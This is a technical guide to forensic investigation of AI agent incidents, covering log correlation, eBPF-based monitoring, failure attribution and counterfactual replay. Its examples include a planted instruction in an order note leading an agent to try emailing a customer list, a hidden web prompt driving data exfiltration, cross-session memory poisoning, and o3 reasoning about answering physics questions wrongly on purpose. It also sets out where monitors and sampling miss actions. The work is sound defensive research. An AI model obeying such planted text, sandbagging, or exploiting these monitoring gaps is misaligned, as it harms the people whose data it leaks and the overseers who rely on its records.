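The same problem comes up with the identity system, which signs people and programs in, and with any safety layer that keeps its own log. In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe how Datadog monitors its own agents. They found that application logs may record an agent's final API call but not the prompt, document or tool result that led to it. They suggest correlating traces with identity and cloud audit logs once an action leaves the application.

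### Google's three log entries

Gemini Enterprise is Google's AI assistant for companies, and it can send prompts to Model Armor for screening. Suppose that, the morning after the refund run, one of the shop's employees pastes the note from order 4471 into the assistant to ask what it means, and Model Armor flags the planted instruction. According to Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs*, a single exchange like this produces three log entries:

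| Entry | Verdict | User | Trace identifier | Join key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `SanitizeOperation`, from Model Armor | Detailed findings | No | No | `client_correlation_id` |
| `StreamAssist`, from the assistant | Not listed | Yes | Yes | `assistToken` |
| `ModelArmorAudit`, from the assistant | Summary | Not listed | Yes | Trace identifier |

The security team would probably start with the first entry, which shows what Model Armor found. To learn who pasted the note, they need the second. The join takes four steps:

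1. Find the `client_correlation_id` label in Model Armor's entry. It has three parts, separated by vertical bars: the letters `AS`, the full name of the assistant and a session token.
2. Split the label at the bars and keep the third part.
3. Read the `assistToken` in each candidate `StreamAssist` entry, and normalise both tokens so that they use the same characters.
4. If the tokens match, take the user, trace identifier and span identifier from the `StreamAssist` entry and the verdict from Model Armor's.

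The third step is necessary because the tokens are in base64, a way of writing binary data as text that has two common alphabets. One uses `+` and `/`. The other uses `-` and `_` instead, which are safe in web addresses. Some programs also add equals signs at the end as padding. Google's method changes hyphens to plus signs and underscores to slashes, then removes the padding. With an invented token:

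```
Model Armor entry     AS|projects/shop/.../assistants/help|Ab-9_xQ=
StreamAssist entry    Ab+9/xQ
both, normalised      Ab+9/xQ
```

A plain text comparison would have missed this match.

The trace identifier from the second entry can then be used to find the third. The third entry's summary verdict adds little information, but it should agree with the detailed one. If it doesn't, the token join may have paired the wrong entries.

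Google also provides a sample script for the join. It fetches at most 100 Model Armor entries and 500 assistant entries from the past hour. If Model Armor had written 5,000 entries in that hour, the script would examine 2 percent of them. The script doesn't list entries it couldn't match. Anyone using it for an investigation would need to change the time range to cover the incident, raise both limits and print the unmatched entries.

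An entry may also be missing because nobody turned on the logging. Model Armor logs the operations that an operator has enabled in its template, according to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* likewise states that operators have to configure the audit log to record guardrail checks.

### Outgoing traffic

If the shop's support agent ran on Gemini Enterprise, the blocked email would be easier to investigate than the pasted note. Tool calls to outside services pass through Google's Agent Gateway, and Model Armor's entries for them include the trace and span identifiers, provided that someone has turned on OpenTelemetry instrumentation. The investigator could find the verdict with a single filter:

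```
resource.type="modelarmor.googleapis.com/SanitizeOperation"
trace="TRACE_ID"
```

Gemini Enterprise calls Model Armor directly for incoming prompts, and the resulting entries have neither identifier. A company could therefore test its search on outgoing traffic, find that it works, and later get no results for a flagged prompt.

A safety product can avoid this by accepting an identifier from the program that calls it. The security company CrowdStrike added this option to its AIDR product in March 2026. Lapine explains that a developer can send the same `span_id` with several requests to group the checks on one turn's input and output, or on all the turns of a conversation. Because the value may not identify a span, an investigator should ask the developers what they used it for.

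### From an action to a sign-in

Suppose the customer list was in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and the agent read it through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data. The investigator would want to know which sign-in gave the agent access.

Microsoft puts two identifiers in the access tokens that its identity system, Entra, issues to programs. The session identifier, `sid`, is shared by all tokens that stem from one interactive sign-in, while `uti` is unique to each token. The logs for Graph, SharePoint, Exchange and Teams record both, so an investigator can search for everything done in a session or narrow the search to one token. Microsoft says that before these identifiers were available, its investigators relied on complex table joins that were often inaccurate.

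The `uti` value has a different field name in each log: Unique Token Identifier in the sign-in log, `SignInActivityId` in the Graph log and `UniqueTokenId` in the Exchange log. Microsoft's sample query joins Graph activity to five sign-in tables, which cover people, applications and other kinds of identity. An unattended agent would probably sign in as an application, so an investigator who searched only the table of interactive sign-ins would miss it.

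The sample query keeps Graph actions even when it finds no matching sign-in. This is sensible because an action without a sign-in may be the one that needs explaining. But the query takes only the last four days from both logs, so if the agent signed in just before that period and acted just after it began, the action would appear to have no sign-in. Certain aggregated Exchange entries and Exchange entries from background processes also lack the identifiers.

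Entra's sign-in log also has a Correlation ID field, but its value depends on what the client program sends, and Microsoft's *Learn about the sign-in log activity details* warns that Entra can't guarantee its accuracy. The token identifier is a better join key because Entra creates it, but it shows only which token a program used, not whether a person or an agent was behind the request.

### Other join keys

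The most reliable keys are identifiers that one system creates for a single operation and passes to another, such as Claude Code's `request_id` and `tool_use_id`. If the shop's guardrail logs the `tool_use_id`, an investigator can exactly match the guardrail's verdict to Claude Code's decision, even when the system was busy.

The shop may be able to use a trace identifier without collecting the agent's spans. Anthropic says that when an application passes its trace context to an Agent SDK session, Claude Code adds trace and span identifiers to its events even if nobody has configured trace export.

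A session identifier is equally exact but links more records. Levine and colleagues built a detection that looks for sessions that contain both a prompt flagged as attempted data theft and sensitive tool output. They treat a match as a possible path for stolen data to investigate, because it doesn't prove that the data left the company.

Transcript identifiers are also precise, but a Claude Code update can break joins that use them. Claude Code saves a transcript of each conversation, and some of its fields match fields in the exported events. Anthropic warns that the transcript format is internal and changes between versions. Even within one version, a join can miss entries, because Claude Code saves each block of a model response as a separate transcript entry, while the `message.uuid` on the response's event identifies only the last one. If the model wrote a sentence to the customer and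 then called the refund tool, a search for that identifier would find the tool call but not the sentence.

If the logs share no identifier, an investigator can compare content hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some text. Identical text always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function different texts almost never do. This works well for checking whether a guardrail examined the exact email that the model wrote, but several things can go wrong:

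- **Truncation.** Claude Code cuts individual tool arguments longer than 512 characters when it logs them. The hash of a shortened email won't match that of the full one.
- **Redaction.** By default, Claude Code replaces the text of each model response with the same marker, `<REDACTED>`. A program that hashes the logged text would give every response the same hash, so all of them would appear to match.
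- **Rewriting.** If a permission decision rewrites a tool's input, the hashes before and after differ even though both belong to one call.
- **Repetition.** If the two payment requests in the refund run had identical text, they would have identical hashes. The hash alone wouldn't show whether there was one request in two logs or two separate requests.

A missing match is therefore weak evidence that two records are unrelated. A match on a long, unusual text strongly suggests that the content was the same, but the records may still describe different events.

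### Matching by time

When nothing else is available, an investigator can look for records from about the same time. The expected number of unrelated records in the search is the request rate multiplied by the length of the window. Suppose the payment service handles 50 requests a second and the investigator searches a four-second window:

```
50 requests per second × 4 seconds = 200 false candidates
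```

The two refunds for order 4471 would be among about 200 other requests, and choosing the nearest in time would be little better than guessing.

Other details can reduce the number of candidates. If 1 request in 100 is a 40-dollar refund, the investigator would expect to find about four identical refunds, two real and two false, and be unable to tell which two belonged to the order. If requests arrive independently, the chance of no false candidate is e^-2, or about 14 percent.

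Rare events are much easier to match. If the shop's guardrail blocks ten emails a day, a four-second window contains 0.0005 unrelated blocks on average:

```
10 / 86,400 seconds × 4 seconds ≈ 0.0005
```

A single block in the window is then very probably the right one. But the calculation assumes that blocks occur at a steady rate, and an attack that triggers dozens of them in a minute would make the match much less certain.

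If one system's clock might be a second ahead of or behind the other's, the investigator has to widen the four-second window to six seconds, which raises the number of false candidates from 200 to 300. The investigator also has to choose the right timestamp. According to Microsoft, a sign-in record in Log Analytics has two. `CreatedDateTime` is when Entra processed the sign-in, and `TimeGenerated` is when Log Analytics stored the record. A search on `TimeGenerated` could miss the real match and still return as many false ones as usual.

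### Watching an agent from outside

One way to avoid joins is to record everything inside the agent's program. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) does this by wrapping the agent's functions, so every record has a trace identifier and a timestamp in the same format. But if the agent starts a shell script, the wrapper doesn't record what the script does.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead records the agent from outside. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run safely inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It collects two streams of data. The first comes from probes on the functions that encrypt and decrypt web traffic, which capture the agent's requests to the model before encryption and the replies after decryption. The second records when programs start, open files or connect to the network. A filter keeps only the activity of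 the agent and its descendants, meaning the programs it starts, the programs those start, and so on.

The two streams have no identifier in common, so AgentSight has to infer the links. It uses three signals:

- **Process lineage:** whether the program that acted descends from the agent.
- **Temporal proximity:** whether the action came shortly after a model reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
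- **Argument matching:** whether text from the reply, such as a file name or web address, also appears in the action.

The time window alone would not be enough. If the agent is compiling software and the machine performs 2,000 file operations a second, half a second contains 1,000 candidates. Process lineage removes other programs' activity, and argument matching helps separate the agent's own tasks. Zheng and colleagues say the signals together establish cause "definitively", but that seems too strong, because two sub-agents could run the same test command at nearly the same moment and all three signals could fit both.

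After linking the events, AgentSight gives them to a second language model, which acts as a security analyst and returns an explanation with a confidence score. In one test, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send a file of user account details to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, from which the second model identified the attack. The test shows that the method can work, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms.

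For the refund run, AgentSight would be useful mainly on the agent's own machine, where it could capture the model's single refund request and the connection to the refund tool's server. That server sent the two payment requests, so someone would have to run AgentSight there as well to capture them.

### Overhead and practical limits

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks with and without AgentSight, running each task three times. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, later repeated the comparison with their own versions of the tasks and five runs each, and also tested their own tool, AgentLoupe. The figures show how much longer each task took:

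| Task | AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling software | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's overhead averaged 2.9 percent in both tests, but it differed a lot between tasks, and some of that difference is probably noise because model response times vary. Bao and colleagues also timed a version of AgentLoupe that only captured data, and compiling with it took 0.1 percent less time than compiling without monitoring. About 3 percent seems a fair estimate of the overhead for these tasks, but it could be different on a server that runs hundreds of agents.

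AgentSight's probes need Linux and administrator rights, and they have to find the agent's encryption functions. Claude Code contains its own copy of the encryption library with the function names removed, so standard probes can't find the functions. eunomia's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026) describes how AgentSight's developers located them by comparing byte patterns with open-source builds of Bun, the software that Claude Code runs on. An update to Claude Code could presumably force the developers to repeat this work.

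According to the package page for eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the software's probes can't record model calls from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, partly because Cursor's traffic is in a different format. AgentSight reads Cursor's own session files instead, so the record no longer comes from outside the agent.

The package page also warns that the captured data can contain prompts, responses and web headers, and should be treated as sensitive. If the agent sent a `traceparent` header with its model request, an investigator should be able to find it among the captured headers and use it to connect AgentSight's records to the application's trace without guessing.

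### Actions that happen later

AgentSight's time window and process filter both fail when an agent arranges for something to happen later. Bao and colleagues tested this with an agent that wrote a malicious script and scheduled it to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler, which is not a descendant of the agent, ran the script long after AgentSight's half-second window had passed, and the script opened a connection for the attacker.

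AgentLoupe handles this by labelling files as well as programs. It labels a model interaction, then passes the label to the programs the agent starts and the files they write. Any program that later opens one of those files also receives the label. In the test, AgentLoupe traced the attacker's connection back to the model interaction that had produced the script. A second test resembled the case of an agent saving an order note to memory. One session wrote a harmful instruction to a file, a later session read the file and followed the instruction, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions.

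Labels can spread until nearly everything on the machine appears connected to the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording a pointer to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or miss a real link, so an investigator should treat a shared label as a lead to check against the contents of the file.

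*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that also follows files from one program to another, but without reading the model's traffic. The tool added between 0.2 and 3.5 percent to running times. It can show that a file came from the agent's activity, but not which prompt led to it. When a program started by the agent ends, the tool deliberately links that program's activity to its parent, even if no data passed between them. This prevents a short-lived program from breaking the chain, but an investigator can't assume that every link in the resulting graph represents a transfer of data.

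## Finding the step that caused a failure

Once an investigator has joined the records of the refund run, it is tempting to conclude that the order note caused the attempted email. That conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | For the order note | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The agent read the note before it tried to send the email | Timestamps or sequence numbers |
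| Dependence | The note's text reached the model call that produced the email | The recorded input of that call |
| Causation | Without the note, the agent would not have tried to send the email | A comparison with runs that lack the note |

The order of the steps is easy to establish but does little to identify the cause, since the refund and the customer's message also came before the email. Checking which earlier steps the email depended on narrows the search less than one might expect, because each model call includes the earlier history, so the refund's result also reached the call that produced the email.

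Matching text is stronger evidence of dependence. If the outside address appears only in the note and in the arguments of the email call, the model almost certainly copied it from the note. This doesn't quite prove that the note caused the failure. A badly written standing instruction might have told the agent to share customer records on request, and the model might have taken only the address from the note.

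An event can also have several causes. The double refund required both a late reply and a program that resent the request without checking. If either had been absent, the customer would have received 40 dollars.

### Reading backwards from the harmful act

The simplest method is to work backwards from the harmful act. An investigator takes each value in the email call's arguments, finds where it first appears in the model's input, and then looks for the step that put it there. Tracing the outside address leads to the result of `look_up_order`, and from there to the note. This might take a few minutes if the shop recorded the text.

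Longer runs take much more work to annotate. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotating 170 failed runs of up to 130 steps took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes per run.

The investigator also has to decide which error to treat as the cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one run, a coordinating agent got into trouble, recovered by handing the task to a different agent, and later invented a file path. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had marked the early trouble, but Barke and colleagues marked the invented path.

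Both definitions require a mistake by an agent. In the refund run, that would be the third model call, which requested the email. The look-up that brought in the note was correct, and the note wasn't a step. A method could therefore identify the right step without identifying the note, which is what the shop most needs to find.

Even careful readers can disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators independently mark the earliest step that needed correcting in each of 536 failed runs. All three chose the same step in 74 percent of the runs.

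The most visible problem may be a late symptom of an earlier error. In one run that Barke and colleagues examined, an agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that assumption. At step 51 a content policy blocked a request, and their automated tool attributed the failure to the block rather than to the assumption. An investigator could make the same mistake with the blocked email.

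### Asking a language model to find the step

The earliest benchmark for automating this work, Who&When, contains 184 failures from systems of several cooperating agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake.

On average across four test settings, the whole-log method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the exact step in only 8.7 percent, less than the 11.6 percent expected from choosing a step at random. Reading the log step by step found the exact step most often, in 14.2 percent of cases, but identified the responsible agent in only 32.1 percent. The paper's summary attributes 53.5 and 14.2 percent to "the best method", although no single method achieved both.

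Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports markedly lower accuracy for steps than for agents across all the methods it compares.

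AgentRx gives the judge, GPT-5 in the main tests, a list of failed checks as well as the run. It generates these checks from the tools' descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. For example, if an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, a check counts the options in the tool's response.

| Study and test set | Failed runs | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
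| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, whole log at once | 184 | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, step by step | 184 | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Barke and colleagues, online shop | 39 | 66.7% | 42.7% |
| Barke and colleagues, web and file tasks | 44 | 71.2% | 36.4% |
| Barke and colleagues, cloud incidents | 42 | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The studies used different models and tasks, so the table doesn't measure progress between them. The scores for cloud incidents are also high partly because the runs were short, with a median of three steps. It is fairer to compare the same judge with and without the failed checks. In the online-shop runs, the judge found the exact step 29.9 percent of the time without the checks and 42.7 percent with them, so it still missed the step in more than half of the runs.

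A high score may also come from the way the annotators assigned the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step without reading anything. On their data it was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Most of the failing agents had given up, and the label went to the point where they did, near the end of the run. In only 66 of 596 failures could replay confirm a step that put success out of reach, and on those the rule did about as well as chance. For the other 530, there may be no good answer to which step caused the failure.

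Language models also tend to choose a step that comes after the one that caused the failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that many of GPT-5.1's answers named a later check or submission in the same chain of errors. *VERSE* (2026), which re-executed recorded runs, concluded that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than it identifies the step. An investigator can reasonably use a judge's answer to decide where to start reading.

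### Failures with a known cause

Researchers can avoid relying on uncertain labels by causing the failures themselves. To build Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, researchers took successful runs, inserted a single error into each, and kept the 12,326 cases that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This shows that the inserted error made the difference, although inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of these runs still have several acceptable answers.

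*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) applied the idea to telemetry. The researchers introduced ten kinds of fault outside the model into five multi-agent applications. For example, tools failed or responded slowly, messages went to the wrong agent, and guardrails approved requests they should have blocked. Five inputs for each fault in each application produced 250 faulty traces, and the researchers added 25 without faults. They then removed anything that revealed the fault and asked five language models to identify its type and the component responsible.

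The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, put the right type first in 24.8 percent of the faulty traces, compared with about 9 percent for random guessing. It named the right component in 31 percent of the traces that had one, and got both right in 22 percent. The study didn't score exact spans, so a correct answer might name the payment tool without identifying which of its calls went wrong.

Accuracy varied widely between types of fault, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-v4-pro had the right answer among its first three guesses for 24 of 25 failed tools, which leave an error in the trace, but for only 1 of 25 bypassed guardrails. A false approval looks the same as a real one to anyone who doesn't know what the policy required. Giving the models a fault-free trace of the same input helped with some faults, but not with bypassed guardrails.

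The models also missed evidence that a simple program could find. One fault made an agent repeat the same call at least three times, and DeepSeek-v4-pro included that fault among its first three guesses in only 2 of 25 cases. Counting identical calls would probably work better, as it would for the double refund. When the researchers ran the model again, its first guess changed in 48 percent of cases, though its overall accuracy barely changed.

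Seyedghorban and colleagues inserted faults into two multi-agent systems to study how far a problem spreads. On each system, they ran each of 30 programming tasks five times without a fault, five times with a one-second delay in a model call, and five times with a one-second delay in a message between agents. In a simple two-agent system, the delayed model call added 1.05 seconds on average and the delayed message 1.3 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system of agents that write software together, the averages were 48 and 59 seconds.

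The medians for ChatDev were much lower, 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret the slowdown as the delay cascading through later steps. But a pause doesn't change the text that the model reads, and ChatDev's agents can take a different route each time, so some of the extra time may be ordinary variation between runs. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how much run times vary without a fault.

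### Graphs of which input fed which output

Unlike a trace's tree, a provenance graph shows where data came from and what used it. PROV-DM, a W3C standard from 2013, has a vocabulary for such graphs. In its terms, part of the refund run looks like this:

```
look_up_order    used             order 4471
look-up result   wasGeneratedBy   look_up_order
model call 3     used             look-up result
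email request    wasGeneratedBy   model call 3
email request    wasDerivedFrom   look-up result
```

A program can build the first four lines from a trace that includes inputs and outputs. The fifth is an inference, perhaps based on the matching address.

Without that fifth kind of link, the graph is only moderately useful, because the model received the whole history and nearly every earlier result therefore has a path to the email. The graph can still rule out text that never reached the model, such as a document that a sub-agent read but didn't pass on. Some attribution methods give a language-model judge similar information. *DeFA* uses the dependencies between steps, and *BLADE* (2026) audits how agents used the information they received.

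Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, propose a graph that also separates influence from support. In their example, a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. When a trace shows only that content flowed from a source to a claim, they record the link as a "candidate" rather than as support. In the refund run, the customer's message and the order record support the refund. The note influenced the email but gave the agent no legitimate reason to send it.

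### Replaying the run with one step changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished run cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. They examined tests in which agents encounter planted instructions. Responses from online services carried 84.9 percent of the successful attacks, but 84.6 percent of the test tasks they could classify used that channel, so the first figure does not show that the channel is especially dangerous.

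To test causation, someone has to change the suspected cause and let the agent continue. For the refund run, an engineer could restore the state just after the look-up, remove the note from the result and leave the rest of the state unchanged. The engineer would also have to remove it from a test copy of the order database, in case the agent read the order again. The payment and mail services would have to be test copies too, or the replay could issue more refunds.

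Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested this method in a simulated back office where agents issue refunds and send emails. A language model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It also replays the original action five times, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any correction. The score is the difference:

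```
effect = success rate with the new action - success rate with the original action
```

In one failed run, the agent had issued refunds for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models proposed a new email at step 43. With the original email, one of five replays succeeded. With the new email, all five succeeded for each of seven models, an increase of 80 percentage points, and four of five succeeded for each of the other two. Another model changed the refund amount one step earlier, which lowered the number of successful replays from three of five to none.

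Two models instead made the agent look up another order at step 34, which raised the successes from none to three of five. Changes at steps 34 and 43 therefore each improved the outcome. Canale and Soulis warn that a correction can work without identifying the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step can make the run succeed.

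Across 62 failures, corrections by the best of 13 models had an average effect of 51.3 points, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Choosing the same step as other models was a poor predictor of a successful correction. GPT-6 Astra chose the step that other models preferred in 87 percent of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth by the effect of its corrections.

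### Why one replay is not enough

An agent can behave differently even when nothing has changed. Luan and colleagues reran each of 536 failures three times from the beginning, with the model's temperature at 0, which is meant to make it always choose the most likely next token. The same failure occurred in 68 percent of reruns, but only 41 percent of the failures recurred in all three.

Some of this variation comes from the provider's servers. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites work showing that a model's calculations can depend on how the server groups requests, which changes with its load. Outside services also cause variation. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request it had answered in the original run.

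Suppose that, over many replays with the order note in place, the support agent tries to email the customer list 60 percent of the time. An engineer removes the note, replays the run once and sees no email. Even if the note made no difference, that would happen 40 percent of the time. Ten replays without an email are much stronger evidence:

```
0.4^10  ≈  0.0001, or about 1 in 9,500
```

If the agent sends the email in 5 percent of replays with the note, ten clean replays without it are weak evidence that the note caused the email, because the chance of getting ten clean replays would be about 60 percent even if removing the note had no effect. The engineer would need 59 clean replays to bring that chance below 5 percent.

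The result may also be less clear-cut. Suppose the agent tries to send the email in 60 percent of replays with the note and 20 percent without it. If the note never discourages an email, about two thirds of the attempts made with the note would not have happened without it:

```
(60 - 20) / 60  ≈  67 percent
```

The engineer still couldn't say for certain whether the original attempt was one of them.

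Luan and colleagues reduced the variation by replaying recorded results up to a chosen step and running the agent live from there. This raised the share of replays with the same failure from 68 to 81 percent. The gain was about 10 percentage points when they reused two or three recorded steps, and 26 points when they reused nine or more.

A rerun can succeed even if the problem hasn't been fixed. One agent had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the web pages it retrieved lacked the data. On a rerun it gave the accepted answer, 30 percent, but acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns.

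Restoring a saved state can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states using a fixed list of actions, no language model, and some tools that failed at random. Restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5 percent tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20 percent rate. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed, and restoring that position removed every difference. An engineer should therefore replay the run unchanged and compare it with the original before testing any correction.

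Removing one step at a time can miss the causes of a failure when several steps are each enough to produce it. If order 4471 had two notes with the same instruction, removing either would leave the other to cause the failure, so the test would wrongly indicate that neither note mattered. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses such cases with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every sequence in which the steps could be added. Here, the first note added causes the failure and the second changes nothing, so averaging over both sequences assigns half the effect to each note. The paper validated the method only on synthetic examples.

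### What ordinary traces leave out

All of these methods depend on what the trace contains. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence. Three omissions make it harder to find a cause.

If the agent had saved the order note and acted on it weeks later, a trace might show that the agent consulted its memory. An investigator would also need to know which item it read, which session wrote that item and where the text came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this the item's lineage.

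Traces also rarely record the evidence behind a claim. If the agent tells a customer that an order qualifies for a refund, the trace may contain both the policy and the agent's statement without recording which passage, if any, the statement relied on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues catalogued more than two dozen benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests the complete chain of provenance.

Changes in outside systems are also easy to miss. An investigator who trusted the timeout in the refund run's trace would count one refund instead of two. Naagarajan and Streif judged success from the final state of a database because successful and failed runs can end with the same polite message. A language model that read only the transcripts called 99 percent of the runs failures.

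### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator can look there for the cause of a failure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that intentions often appear in this text before any action reveals them. It quotes OpenAI's o3, which wrote during a test that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should deliberately answer incorrectly. An investigator who saw only the wrong answers might have concluded that the model wasn't able to answer the questions.

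In a contrasting example from the same paper, o3 considered in its reasoning whether to underperform, but then answered honestly. A stated plan therefore doesn't prove that the model followed it.

If an investigator finds no objection to the order note in the model's reasoning, that is also only weak evidence that the model checked the instruction and found it legitimate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers placed identical wrong claims either in a model's own reasoning or in messages from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims was 23 to 93 percentage points higher, depending on the case, when the claims seemed to come from outside the model's own reasoning. A model may therefore repeat an error from its own reasoning that it would have pointed out in a tool's response.

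The deployer may have no access to the model's reasoning. Canale and Soulis report how many hidden reasoning tokens each model used, but a deployer can't tell from a token count why the model chose an action.

When the model's written reasoning is available, engineers can use it to form a hypothesis and test it with a replay. For example, if the model wrote that it was following an instruction in the order note to send the customer list, an engineer can remove the note, replay the run several times, and count how often the agent still tries to send the list. If the attempts stop, the stated reason fits the evidence, but if they continue at the same rate, the note was probably not the reason.

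## What sampling, redaction and deletion remove

An engineer can replay a run only if its records still exist. Companies discard many records, mostly to save money or protect privacy. One common method is sampling, or keeping only some traces.

### Choosing at the start of a trace

With head sampling, a program decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it, usually at random. Honeycomb explains that OpenTelemetry's software never creates spans for a trace it has decided not to keep, so nobody can recover them later.

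The services that handle a request have to make the same choice. Suppose the shop's web application, its agent and the refund tool's server each keep 1 percent of requests. The chance that all three keep their part of a given run is:

```
each service chooses independently:  0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01  =  1 in 1,000,000
all three share one choice:          0.01                =  1 in 100
```

Suppose three components each sample 1% of a million agent runs. If each component decides independently which runs to record, about one run leaves a complete trace and 29,700 leave only fragments. Sharing one sampling decision per run across all three components leaves about 10,000 complete traces and no fragments.

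Services can make the same decision about whether to keep a trace, without communicating, if they all use the trace identifier as the random number. For example, each might keep only traces whose identifiers fall in the lowest 1 percent of possible values. Alternatively, the first service can pass its decision on in the flags field of `traceparent`, and later services can follow it. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends the second method as the default for most systems.

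Both methods work only within a single trace. The overnight program that enters refunds in the ledger has its own trace, so at a 1 percent sampling rate the shop would keep both that trace and the refund run's trace about once in 10,000 times. If a customer's conversation has three turns, each with its own trace, the chance of keeping the whole conversation is again one in a million, unless the shop samples by conversation identifier.

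Google's first production version of Dapper kept about 1 trace in 1,024. In a test on web search, tracing every request increased the average response time by 16.3 percent, while tracing 1 in 1,024 caused no measurable delay. Sigelman and colleagues argued that this was enough for a busy service, because any notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. The same rate could miss important events in quieter services, so Google began to replace the fixed sampling rate with a target number of traces per unit of time. It also discarded more traces during collection to limit storage. Even so, Dapper produced over a terabyte of sampled data a day, which its users wanted to keep for at least two weeks.

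Sampling can catch recurring faults. If the shop's retry code has caused 300 double refunds, a 1 percent sample of traces has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and one may be enough to find the bug. But a finance team that asks about a single order, such as 4471, has a 99 percent chance of finding no trace for it.

Google's concern about speed matters much less for agents, whose model calls often take seconds. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that OpenTelemetry tracing added only 0.1 percent to request time. The main remaining reason to sample is the cost of storage.

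### Choosing after the trace ends

With tail sampling, the OpenTelemetry Collector holds a trace's spans for a while and then applies rules to them. The shop might use these:

```
keep 100%  if any span has the status ERROR
keep 100%  if any guardrail decision is "deny" or "modify"
keep 100%  if the agent called issue_refund or send_email
keep   1%  of the rest
```

The error rule alone could miss the blocked email. Anthropic lists the spans for model requests, tool executions and hooks as the Claude Code spans that can end with an error. A blocked call never reaches execution, and its remaining spans end with the status `UNSET`. In the refund run, the error rule would keep the trace only because the payment happened to time out. The guardrail rule is more dependable, but it works only if the guardrail writes its decision on a span.

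The third rule covers harmful actions that neither fail nor get blocked. If the model had mistakenly requested two refunds, both could have succeeded without an error. A rule based on denials would also miss the bypassed guardrails in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Tail sampling can also discard a long run before its most important action happens. According to OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), the Collector applies its rules after 30 seconds by default. The refund run would finish in time, but Zhang and colleagues show one span that lasted 132 seconds. If an agent reads the order note in the first 30 seconds and tries to send the email four minutes later, the Collector may already have dropped the trace as unremarkable, in which case it drops the late spans too.

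An even longer run can leave a misleading partial trace. The Collector holds 50,000 traces by default, so at a million runs a day it stops tracking a trace after about 70 minutes. If the agent tries to send the email after that, the Collector treats the late spans as a new trace and the guardrail rule keeps them. The investigator then finds the blocked email but not the look-up that returned the note.

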